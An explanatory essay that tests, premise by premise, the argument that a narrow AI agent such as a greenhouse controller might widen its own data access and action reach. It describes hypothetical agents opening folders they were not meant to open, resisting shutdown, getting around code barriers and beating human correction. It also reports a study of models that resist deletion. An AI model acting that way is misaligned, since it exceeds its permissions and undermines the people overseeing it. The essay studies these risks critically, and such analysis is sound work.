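# Why AI agents with narrow goals might start self-improvement loops that widen their access to data and physical action

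## The argument and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Writers on AI risk often combine the two ideas to argue that an AI system with a single limited task would seek more data, more ways to act and better internal workings because these could help it do the task better. They also argue that each success would make the next one easier. If this is right, a system could come to act far beyond its task without anyone giving it an ambitious goal. Researchers dispute nearly every step of the argument, and reasons to accept one step often don't support the next.

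### One turn of the loop

A company that grows tomatoes puts a software agent in charge of its greenhouse and gives it one instruction, to maximise the yield. The agent's only inputs are readings from four thermometers, two humidity sensors and a water meter. It can only open and close twelve irrigation valves and turn six heaters up or down.

All four thermometers hang by the door, where the air is cold. The manager adds ten more along the rows, and the new readings show that the far end is three degrees too warm. The agent turns down the heaters there, and the harvest rises from 100 tonnes a season to 104 (the figures are illustrative). The company sets aside part of the extra income as a budget for the agent, gives it an account on the company network, and lets it order parts up to a monthly limit. The agent orders cameras to photograph the leaves and reads five years of harvest records.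 With this additional data, it can begin a second turn of the loop.

People approved that whole turn, and most growers would call it good management. The dispute is about agents that make such gains without being asked. Using its network account, the greenhouse agent might come across a second greenhouse's climate logs in a folder the manager never meant it to open, and use them because they improve its forecasts. The approved turn made this possible, since an agent that can only control valves and heaters cannot read a folder.

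An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions according to an objective. An objective is narrow if it concerns one limited result, here the tonnes of tomatoes, however wide the agent's abilities may be. A language model that could also draft contracts or plan freight has a narrow objective if the harvest is its only task. Inputs are everything the agent can observe or learn from, including the thermometers, the harvest records and, if it is connected, the web. Outputs are everything it can use to change something, including orders for parts and staff who act on its e-mailed requests, as well as heaters and valves.

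An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The agent seeks leaf cameras, for example, only because they help it grow tomatoes. Self-improvement is a change an agent makes to its weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), software, memory, tools, computing power or successors that raises its later performance. An agent improves itself if it retrains its own forecasting program on pictures from a new camera, but adding the camera only widens its inputs. Talk of goals and choices need not imply an inner life. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), which disputes the self-improvement step, the legal scholar Peter Salib allows readers to take all such words as metaphors. His argument requires only that a capable agent will act as if it had goals and beliefs.

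A feedback loop is a process whose result feeds into its own next round. Whether the loop grows or fades depends on its loop gain, which is the size of the next improvement divided by the size of the present one. If the greenhouse gains 4 tonnes, then 3, then 2.25, the loop gain is 0.75. If it stays at 0.75, the total gain will be less than 16 tonnes, no matter how many rounds follow. Gains of 4, 5 and 6.25 tonnes have a loop gain of 1.25, and they keep growing until something outside the loop, such as the amount of sunlight on the roof, stops them.

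### The six premises

The argument has six premises:

1. The agent can find actions that change its own inputs, outputs or workings.
2. More data would raise its expected score.
3. More ways to act would also raise its expected score.
4. The agent can improve itself with what it gains, and would choose to.
5. Each gain makes the next one large enough for the loop to grow.
6. Permissions, costs and detection do not stop the loop.

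Premises 1 to 3 show, at most, that the agent would benefit from wider access. Whether it would start a self-improvement loop depends on premise 4, which requires both that it can retrain itself and that it would choose to. An agent that can retrain itself may not do so, for instance because retraining could change its objective. Premises 5 and 6 determine whether a loop that has started keeps growing outside a laboratory.

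People who debate the argument often have different conclusions in mind. The weak conclusion is that the agent will at some point widen its access in a way that nobody requested. The strong conclusion is that its access will keep widening and people will be unable to stop it. Reading the second greenhouse's logs would satisfy the weak conclusion. This can happen without self-improvement if a suitable action is available to the agent, the action offers some advantage, the agent chooses to take it, and the permissions have one gap.

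The strong conclusion needs all six premises, and the last two must stay true on every turn of the loop while the company looks for ways to stop the agent. A single well-documented incident could therefore establish the weak conclusion for the agent concerned but give little support to the strong one. Even if the strong conclusion is false, the loop could still do harm, because an agent whose loop stops after three turns may still control somebody else's heating.

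### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician Irving John Good described the self-improvement loop in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person, and he expected one to be built by 2000. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the paper's abstract, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

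Good's loop begins with a machine that surpasses humans at everything, and a greenhouse controller is far below that level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into premises and noted that, in principle, a system far below human level could start the same process if it could improve itself or design better systems, although he thought it unclear whether any such system would exist. He also showed that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence, only a "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning one whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. His candidate is programming skill. Other abilities grow with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it. This limits how far the argument applies to the greenhouse agent, since better programs may or may not bring it more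 valves, money or tomatoes.

Chalmers thought his argument depended most on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Premise 5 is a similar claim that also covers data and means of action. Chalmers noted that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. With diminishing returns, a 10% increase might yield 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, which is a loop gain of one half.

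His conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has. Defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. This condition is reasonable for a philosopher asking what could happen, but under realistic conditions much of the dispute is about disinclination and prevention, so the six premises address both. Disinclination would make the second half of premise 4 false, and active prevention would make premise 6 false.

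The idea that an AI system with a modest, harmless goal can still do harm comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he argued that unless its builders design it very carefully, such a robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

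Omohundro argued that self-improvement is valuable to an agent because its effects last. A good move helps in one game, whereas a more efficient algorithm or faster learning helps in every later game. Likewise, in the greenhouse, a well-chosen valve setting helps for an afternoon and a better forecasting program helps for years. He also warned that a change to the agent's own code might accidentally alter its goals, which would be a disaster when judged by its present goals, so the agent would study itself closely before making any change. He argued more briefly that an agent would seek resources because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal.

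He also had an answer to premise 6. He argued that an intelligent enough robot would treat barriers around its code as a problem to solve, and could, for example, build a second agent to run the modified program. This argument relies on the robot's ingenuity, so it applies to systems that are, in his phrase, "sufficiently powerful", and he gives no measure of how powerful that is in the lecture. A barrier that would not hold such a system may still hold a weaker one.

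*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, disputes the chess example itself. It points out that a chess program searches a space of chess moves that its programmers have defined. More computing power lets the program search that space more thoroughly, but it cannot lead the program to steal computers, because theft is not a chess move and the program's goal has no meaning outside the game. The post also grants that if programmers do include actions beyond the game, they should expect the program to find the strategies Omohundro described.

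This is the most useful objection to premise 1. It is right about the greenhouse agent on its first day, when the agent could choose only valve and heater settings. It no longer applies once the agent has a network account and a purchasing limit, because the agent can then also consider actions that use files and orders. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends partly on what the company connects to the agent and partly on the agent's ability, since an agent may have a useful action available and never find it.

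The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed Omohundro's drives into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he named are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do them.

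Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much larger readership. The conditions he attached to them in the paper matter a good deal for narrow agents. Knowledge and intelligence take time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He claimed a very high value for cognitive enhancement only when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. He also wrote that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it. The greenhouse agent is in that position, at least at first.

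One of his footnotes points to the opposite conclusion. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more resources after making the last one, to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would still have a reason to run it if it gave up nothing by doing so. On this reasoning, a modest target does not stop the expansion, though a penalty for further effort might.

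Later philosophers have doubted whether convergence is as general as Bostrom's formulation suggests. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random. It concludes that such an agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival, its cognitive enhancement, new technology or its stock of resources, although instrumental rationality does bias its choices in three other respects. This counts against the claim that nearly any goal would lead an agent to pursue these things. It tells us less about a given narrow agent, whose incentives depend on its particular objective. Companies do not choose objectives at random, and an agent meant to raise tomato yields has an obvious use for more thermometers.

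### Tools and agents

Omohundro and Bostrom both had in mind systems that act on their own conclusions. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied risks from advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that much useful AI does not act on its conclusions. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definition of a tool as a system that calculates from existing data which action would maximise some quantity, then presents the calculation to a person, along with other options and likely intermediate results. An agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could and has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

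A tool in the greenhouse would print a schedule, and a grower would turn the valves. How much safety this adds depends on the grower. A grower who reads the schedule critically is the kind of check that must be overcome for premise 6 to hold. But if the grower follows every line without looking, the grower is an output of the system in the sense defined above, and the tool differs from an agent only by a short delay. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes that tools would stay tools.

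In 2022, the German writer Karl von Wendt brought the debate closer to narrow systems by arguing that an AI could escape human correction before it was generally intelligent. He defined an AI as uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly all the measures people take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. He reasoned that such an AI would have to outperform the people trying to stop it in that particular situation, but could be worse than them at many other things.

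## What makes an agent narrow

Von Wendt's AI could be worse than people at many things, but his definition does not limit its task or the actions it can take. Writers on AI use "narrow" for limits on ability, task or actions. Premise 1 is that the agent can find actions that change its own inputs, outputs or workings. Some kinds of narrowness rule this out, while others hardly affect it.

The greenhouse agent has a narrow objective, the tomato yield. An agent's competence is narrow if it is good at only one kind of task. Its permitted actions are narrow if it can reach few tools and systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents work across company boundaries, uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach, including its tools, permissions and the systems it can communicate with. An objective is bounded if it has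 a stated end, such as a deadline, a budget or a level that counts as enough. "Raise the yield" is narrow but unbounded, whereas "reach 104 tonnes by October and spend at most €2,000" is both narrow and bounded.

An agent can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. The five systems below differ in similar ways.

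| System | Objective | Competence | Permitted actions | End of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Narrow: one temperature | Narrow | Heating on or off | A set level, but no deadline |
| AlphaGo Zero | Narrow: win at Go | Narrow | One legal move per turn | The end of the game |
| Trading program | Narrow: profit on one account | Narrow | Orders on a live market | Usually none |
| Recommender system | Narrow: clicks or viewing time | Narrow | Choosing what each user sees next | Usually none |
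| General language model told to check invoices | Narrow: correct invoices | Broad | Whatever the company connects | Depends on the instruction |

Researchers disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it because it only compares the current temperature with a set value and never weighs what the situation means. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what to count as a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal. Premise 1 is false of the thermostat on either view, because turning the heating on or off will never give it a second sensor.

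If the trading program can reinvest its profits, each profitable trade lets it place larger orders, so its ordinary work widens its outputs. The recommender's choices determine which clicks it later learns from, so its ordinary work changes its inputs. Both systems have some of the actions premise 1 requires, though neither has general competence.

### Why AlphaGo Zero never sought more processors

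AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Like the chess program in the Utrecht blog post, it looked ahead through possible moves, so more processors would probably have made it stronger, but it never tried to get more.

As with chess, the permitted actions kept the program narrow. A Go board has 361 points, and on each turn the program could place a stone on a legal point or pass, so it had at most 362 options. Its neural network gave each option a probability, and training moved probability from weaker options to stronger ones. No amount of training could reward an attempt to get processors, because none of the options let the program make one.

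The program also had no information about processors. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) gives the general rule that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs too. A system can infer some things it was never told, but only within limits. His example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

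If DeepMind had added a 363rd option, "use another processor for the rest of this game", with no penalty for choosing it, AlphaGo Zero would probably have learned to choose it often. Its objective and competence would have been just as narrow. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a narrow set of actions can prevent the loop, but gives little reason to think that a narrow objective would.

### The dilemma

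To plan the loop, an agent has to represent where its data come from, what it can change, and how a change to either would affect its score. This requires strategic awareness, the ability to represent itself as part of the world it plans about. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith introduced the term for systems that represent with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from power over people and their surroundings. Von Wendt uses it in a less demanding sense, for an AI's recognition that it is part of its own plan and can make decisions about itself. He stresses that this does not require consciousness.

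Critics can object that the argument applies only to general AI, because a narrow agent would not plan the loop. To plan it, an agent must be able to represent its own inputs and outputs, which requires knowing about accounts, software, suppliers and people. An agent that knows about all of these is no longer narrow in competence.

The second half of the dilemma is slightly too strong. An engineer could write a program that calculates where one more thermometer would most reduce the greenhouse's forecasting errors. It would represent its own inputs and be useless at everything else. But it could plan only the kind of step its designer had described, so it would request thermometers for as long as they helped and never search another greenhouse's folder.

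A more important reply is that the dilemma concerns competence, whereas the six premises concern agents with narrow objectives, such as a general language model whose only task is to check invoices. Drexler's favourite example, machine translation, also combines broad knowledge with a narrow task, which is to turn one string of characters into another. A good translator needs to know about sport, history, chemistry and human motives, so developers train translation systems on very large and varied collections of text.

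This reply succeeds, but anyone who gives it accepts that the dangerous cases involve broadly competent systems. It also leaves out that a system may know a great deal without ever applying it to its own situation. A translation system may have learned from its training text how companies buy computers. If it can only return a translated sentence, it cannot act on this knowledge, and if its task ends with the sentence, it has little reason to try. A model with a company e-mail account and an instruction to keep improving invoice accuracy has the means to act on such knowledge and a possible reason to do so.

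### Loops that nobody plans

The dilemma also assumes that an agent must plan the loop to enter it. But an agent can find a useful action by trial and error, without a plan, and training then makes that action more likely. One program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing the course. It didn't have to understand the scoring to learn this, because circling had earned more points.

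Trial and error works poorly when a useful action takes many steps and the agent is rewarded only after the last one. Suppose that getting access to a database takes six particular steps, and that an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 10 chance of taking each. It will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. It will do much better if the early steps are also rewarded. The trading program gets such early rewards because each profitable trade raises its score and adds to its capital.

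Imitation can reduce the difficulty further. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares AI agents with brains, points out that human text already contains the results of people's efforts to get things done, including solutions, procedures and corrected mistakes. A model trained on this text starts with much that would be hard to rediscover by exploration. If it has learned how employees ask for access from thousands of e-mails, it might take each of the six steps with a probability of 0.8. It would then complete the sequence about one time in four, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. These probabilities are invented, but they show why results from agents that learn from scratch may be a poor guide to language models.

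The reply has a limit because, as Drexler makes clear, developers can separate learning from performance and release each version of a system as a fixed piece of software. A trained agent then does its job without any reward. It may keep a habit from training, but its weights won't acquire new ones unless somebody continues to train it, as a company does when it retrains its recommender every night on the latest clicks. Software around a fixed model can also provide some of this learning. Zhu and Cai describe Reflexion, a method in which an agent keeps written feedback on its failures and uses it to do better in later attempts, with no change to the weights.

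Agents with narrow competence can therefore start loops without planning them, but these loops tend to follow paths where nearly every step is rewarded. A recommender could come to favour videos that bring in more clicks, and therefore more data, even if it has no internal representation of data. It would be much less likely to discover how to get a password from an administrator, because it has no action resembling a request and would get no reward for partial success.

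### People who supply the plan

People who work with a narrow system can supply all the planning it lacks, because they know its purpose, can see what limits it, and have budgets. For example, AlphaGo Zero had no way to request processors, but the engineers at DeepMind could decide how many it got.

Von Wendt and several collaborators later called a lasting combination of this kind a man-machine system, in which one or more people consistently work with one or more AIs towards a specific goal. One of their examples is a company that tries to maximise its shareholder value. The people provide the goal, knowledge of the world and strategic awareness, while the AI provides particular skills in which it outperforms humans, such as hacking or manipulating a market. The greenhouse company and its agent formed a much milder version when the manager bought more thermometers.

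Drexler describes the same mechanism in less alarming terms, as a "tropism", by analogy with a plant's growth towards light. Software that provides a valuable service tends to survive and receive more resources, because its users want to keep it and will pay for it. This happens without any plan inside the software, just as an economy can grow without a will of its own. From a distance, though, it can look like a drive for self-preservation or acquisition.

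This reply to the dilemma shows that a system with narrow competence can take part in a loop that widens its access. It does not support the weak conclusion, that the agent will widen its access in a way nobody requested, because in these cases somebody requested it. The people who approve each round of the loop can also refuse the next one.

Von Wendt and his collaborators think the combination is unstable because, as the AI becomes more capable, the people depend on it more and control it less, until they are no longer needed. One argument is that developers could probably train a model to predict what the people in the system would do. But predicting when the greenhouse manager will sign an order does not give a model the authority to sign it. Someone must give it that authority, or it must find a way around the requirement. Whether the combination is unstable therefore depends on how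 readily people hand over their authority, as well as how well a model can imitate them.

### Von Wendt's contest and Drexler's services

Von Wendt supports his claim about uncontrollable AI by using a game as an analogy for the conflict between an AI and the people who want to correct it. The AI plans how to reach a target state of the world, and it wins what he calls the "game of dominance" if it gets there despite their resistance. AI systems have beaten the best human players at many games without being generally intelligent, and he argues that an AI could win this one without general intelligence too, although it is far more complex. Manipulating people could be especially useful, while skill at moving through space might matter little. Self-improvement would make the AI stronger over time, but he does not think the AI needs it to win the first time.

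However, the AI would need strategic awareness, a model of the real world, the ability to plan with that model and revise the plan when people respond, and some way to act through machines or people. A system that met these requirements would have broad but uneven abilities, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had a single skill. The comparison with board games is also weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself as often as its training required, under rules that its opponent could not change. People who are losing to an AI can cut its power, call in outside help or close its bank account, and the AI cannot replay the conflict many times to learn what works.

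Strategic awareness alone does not determine what an agent will do, though von Wendt also claims that such awareness automatically produces instrumental goals. An agent that recognises its dependence on a thermometer can work out that losing it would hurt its forecasts. Whether the agent should then acquire a spare depends on what the spare costs and how long the task lasts.

Kasirzadeh (2024) writes in a footnote to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the conventional picture of a sudden AI catastrophe stays the same if the AI is extremely capable but narrow rather than general. But Kasirzadeh assumes that this narrow AI already has uncontrollable capabilities, which von Wendt needs to establish.

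Drexler, by contrast, expects advanced AI to consist mainly of services, which are tasks that systems perform for clients. He writes that services are typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and stockpiling computers for the future would only make it slower and more expensive. Other people and systems choose its tasks, supply its computing power, check its work and install its upgrades, and Drexler argues that each of these jobs is also bounded. AI could still improve AI very quickly by automating research, without any single system having to improve itself.

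He gives two reasons why such services would be safe. One is that developers who optimise a system for a task will remove abilities the task doesn't need, because those abilities cost money. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and in his view an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route. This prediction has held up poorly, because many people now translate with general language models that can also plan a route, since one model can serve many purposes.

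His other reason is that restrictions at a system's boundary work regardless of what the system knows. As long as the restrictions hold, even a highly capable model cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have and cannot get. For example, an invoice checker with no network access cannot read a colleague's folder, even if it knows what such folders usually contain.

Drexler also concedes that human organisations or AI agents using bounded services are likely to pursue Bostrom's instrumental goals eagerly, even though pursuing those goals would make the services themselves worse. A company might use a hundred bounded services in an unbounded effort to increase its profits.

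Von Wendt and Drexler describe different arrangements, and the same language model could work in either. In von Wendt's, it keeps a goal for months and makes new plans when people interfere. In Drexler's, it receives an invoice, returns an answer and stops. For agents with narrow tasks, much of their disagreement is about which arrangement companies will choose. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* counts Drexler's services among three approaches to building agents and predicts that development will drift away from them unless people deliberately resist. At present, software outside the model often decides when an agent should stop, which tool it should use and how it should recover from an error. As developers train models on the results of long sequences of actions, the models increasingly learn to make these decisions themselves. The paper supports its forecast with examples and doesn't measure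 the rate of change, but it identifies a real pressure against Drexler's arrangement.

### Where the agent ends and its software begins

The invoice checker consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the two together as the agent and holds that they jointly determine its behaviour. Zhu and Cai also include the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task in their unit of analysis. They cite SWE-agent, a programming agent, as evidence that a better interface between a model and a computer can change what the agent achieves even when the model stays the same.

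This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy than a focus on weights would suggest. Suppose the invoice checker can edit the text file that holds its working instructions. It can then change how it works by rewriting a paragraph, with no training run and no access to its weights. This counts as changing itself if the agent includes the scaffold, and as changing its environment if the agent is only the weights, but its performance on tomorrow's invoices will be the same either way. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. Moving the boundary between agent and environment leaves the behaviour of many existing algorithms unchanged, although it can change whether the assumptions behind a mathematical analysis hold.

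The scaffold can also make a system look narrower than it is. A model may perform badly because its tools are awkward or its instructions are poorly laid out, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a seemingly minor fix can then make the system much more capable. A company that tested the invoice checker with a clumsy scaffold might conclude that it could never navigate the network, then discover after a routine software update that it can.

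Observers can draw an agent's boundary where they like, but where a model draws its own boundary may affect what it does. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five openly available models to give different answers about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but included no wish to survive.

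Hao and Ho then presented the models with scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these five things. Models that identified with their weights rejected deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for models that identified with the running process, but only 8 for those that identified with their goal. Resistance to ending the other things mostly fell. Models that identified with their weights also approved being replaced by an identical copy in 74% of cases, compared with 47% for the original models, but approved replacement by an unrelated system in only 18%.

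If these tendencies carry over to agents, the model's idea of itself could affect which steps of a self-improvement loop it accepts. An agent that identifies with its weights might resist retraining, while one that identifies with its goal might let new weights replace the old ones as long as the goal survived. But Hao and Ho's models chose among labelled options in written scenarios. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions need not predict the behaviour of an agent built on it, because the agent has different inputs and outputs, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently. A model that objects to retraining in a multiple-choice test might allow it without comment when it is one item on a long list of maintenance jobs.

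## Why an agent with one task would want more data

An agent that can widen its inputs (premise 1) also needs a reason to do so. The reason is that more data would raise its expected score (premise 2). Decision theory measures this gain with the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected result rises if it can observe something before it chooses.

### What a blight test is worth

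Suppose that blight, a leaf disease, breaks out in the greenhouse in one season out of five and destroys 40 tonnes of tomatoes. A spray prevents the whole loss if the agent applies it before the first symptoms, but it also slows the plants' growth, which costs 10 tonnes. (These figures are invented too.)

If the agent sprays every season, it loses 10 tonnes a season. If it never sprays, it loses 40 tonnes with a probability of 0.2, or 8 tonnes a season on average. Without data, its best choice is therefore never to spray. A perfect test would let it spray only when blight was coming, so it would lose 10 tonnes with a probability of 0.2, or 2 tonnes on average. The test would therefore save an average of 6 tonnes a season.

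The general formula is:

VoI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U | a, x] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here x is a possible result of the observation, P(x) is its probability, a is an action, and E[U | a, x] is the expected score of that action once the agent knows the result. The first term is the average score of an agent that looks and then takes the best action for what it saw. The second is the highest average score it can get without looking. For the blight test, the formula gives −2 − (−8) = 6.

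Even perfectly accurate data have no value for a choice they cannot change. If the spray cost 50 tonnes, the same test would be worth nothing, because even an agent that knew blight was coming would accept the loss of 40 tonnes rather than spray.

The value of a perfect test is the most that any data can add to a decision. Cameras, soil probes and weather reports together can't add more than 6 tonnes a season to the spraying decision. Each of the agent's other decisions has its own limit, and the total of these limits is the gap between the present harvest and the harvest of an agent that knew everything but had the same valves, heaters and spray. New ways to act can raise the limit. If the agent had only the 50-tonne spray and then got access to the 10-tonne one, the test would immediately become useful.

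### Free information and the ideal chooser

In 1967 Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, proved that free information never lowers the expected result of an ideal decision-maker. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces the proof to a comparison between choosing now and looking first. Someone who chooses now has to pick one action for every possible state of the world, so the most they can expect is the highest average result of any single action. If they look first, they can pick the best action for each thing they might learn, and the average of those best results is never lower. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is greater than zero if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. He also found a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s,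 and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another forerunner to 1931.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the mathematician David Blackwell extended the idea to imperfect sources. He called one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first everything it could achieve with the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture for economists, explains that a better-informed chooser cannot be worse off because it can always ignore the extra information and imitate the less-informed one.

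If dirt on the lens makes the camera in the blight test give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the agent loses 3.4 tonnes a season on average, and the camera is worth 4.6 tonnes instead of 6. If the camera is wrong 45% of the time, a warning raises the probability of blight only from 0.2 to about 0.23. Spraying reduces the expected loss only if that probability is above 0.25 (10 tonnes divided by 40), so the agent ignores the warning and the camera is worth nothing, although its pictures still carry some information.

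Some of the conditions of Good's theorem fail in ordinary situations. One condition is that gathering the data must not change what matters to the choice. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. In Schwarz's example, a reader would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. In the greenhouse, a test that involves cutting leaves might spread the disease.

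Information can also harm an agent when others know the agent will have it and act accordingly. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes games in which the first player to move has an advantage and the second loses by seeing that move. Suppose two growers supply one town. If the first knows the second will read its planting plan, it can commit to a huge crop, and the second then does best to plant less. The first would not have this reason to overplant if it knew the second could not see the plan.

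Other exceptions depend on which theory of rational choice the agent follows. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of blight somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. An agent that follows this theory may refuse a free look because looking would itself be a sign of something bad.

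These exceptions matter little for a greenhouse agent that reads a thermometer. Premise 2 holds for that agent as long as the reading takes no resources and the agent uses it well, but those two conditions are harder to meet.

### Costs and deadlines

Acquiring data usually takes resources, and the agent may have little time to use the data. Acquisition is worthwhile only if the gain per period times the number of periods left is greater than what the agent gives up. Suppose a blight test kit would add 6 tonnes to each season's harvest, but would use up money that could have bought enough fertiliser to add 20 tonnes in total. With four seasons left, the kit would add 24 tonnes, so an agent that cared only about the harvest would buy it. With three left, the kit would add only 18 tonnes, so the agent would buy the fertiliser.

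A deadline can therefore remove the incentive to buy sensors without any rule against buying them. If the company replaces the agent every year and scores it on one season's harvest, the agent has no reason to buy a kit that costs 20 tonnes and returns 6. But if the agent's objective also counts harvests after its replacement, it may still have a reason to buy the kit.

The deadline weakens the incentive to gather data much less when the data are very easy to get. The agent can read the climate logs in the second greenhouse's folder with a moment's computing, so they are worth reading even if they save only a few kilos in its last week. The incentive disappears only when no remaining decision depends on the data, as with a blight test after the last date for spraying.

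The agent also measures the cost in the rule by its own objective, in tonnes of tomatoes. The neighbour's loss of privacy counts only if the company builds it into the objective or the agent expects to lose something, such as its network account, if people find out. If the agent puts the chance of discovery at one in ten and the account is worth 30 tonnes, the expected loss from opening the folder is 3 tonnes.

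### Gwern's argument for systems that choose

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more broadly that a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments will learn better than one that only answers questions. Gwern orders these choices by level, starting with those made inside a calculation and moving outwards.

| Level | What the system chooses | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
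| Computation | Which parts of an input to study, and for how long | Examining a spotted leaf for longer than a healthy one |
| Training | How strongly to adjust itself, and on which stored examples | Practising on the forecasts it got most wrong |
| Data selection | Which new examples to ask for | Requesting photographs of early blight |
| Design | The structure and settings of the model | Trying a larger forecasting network |
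| Environment | Which experiments to run | Keeping one row of plants drier than the rest |

Choosing which data to collect helps because most data are redundant. A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another dog. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose blight spores germinate above some exact humidity, and the agent wants to find this threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly a thousand trials at random humidities. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each trial halves the uncertainty, and ten are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real trials are noisier, so the saving would usually be smaller.

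Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool by declining to act, and do better wherever action helps. This applies Blackwell's reasoning to actions and has a similar weakness. The agent must learn when acting is useful, and Gwern concedes that this uses data and computing power, so a system with more choices can be less efficient for a long time.

He also argues that firms have an economic reason to remove human supervisors. If a supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. A short online essay, *Tools want to become agents*, goes further and argues that a tool asked for the best plan would often recommend turning itself into an agent, since the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources. One commenter replied that a tool told to complete a finite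 task and stop would have no reason to recommend this. Another answered that the plan it printed before stopping could still contain the recommendation.

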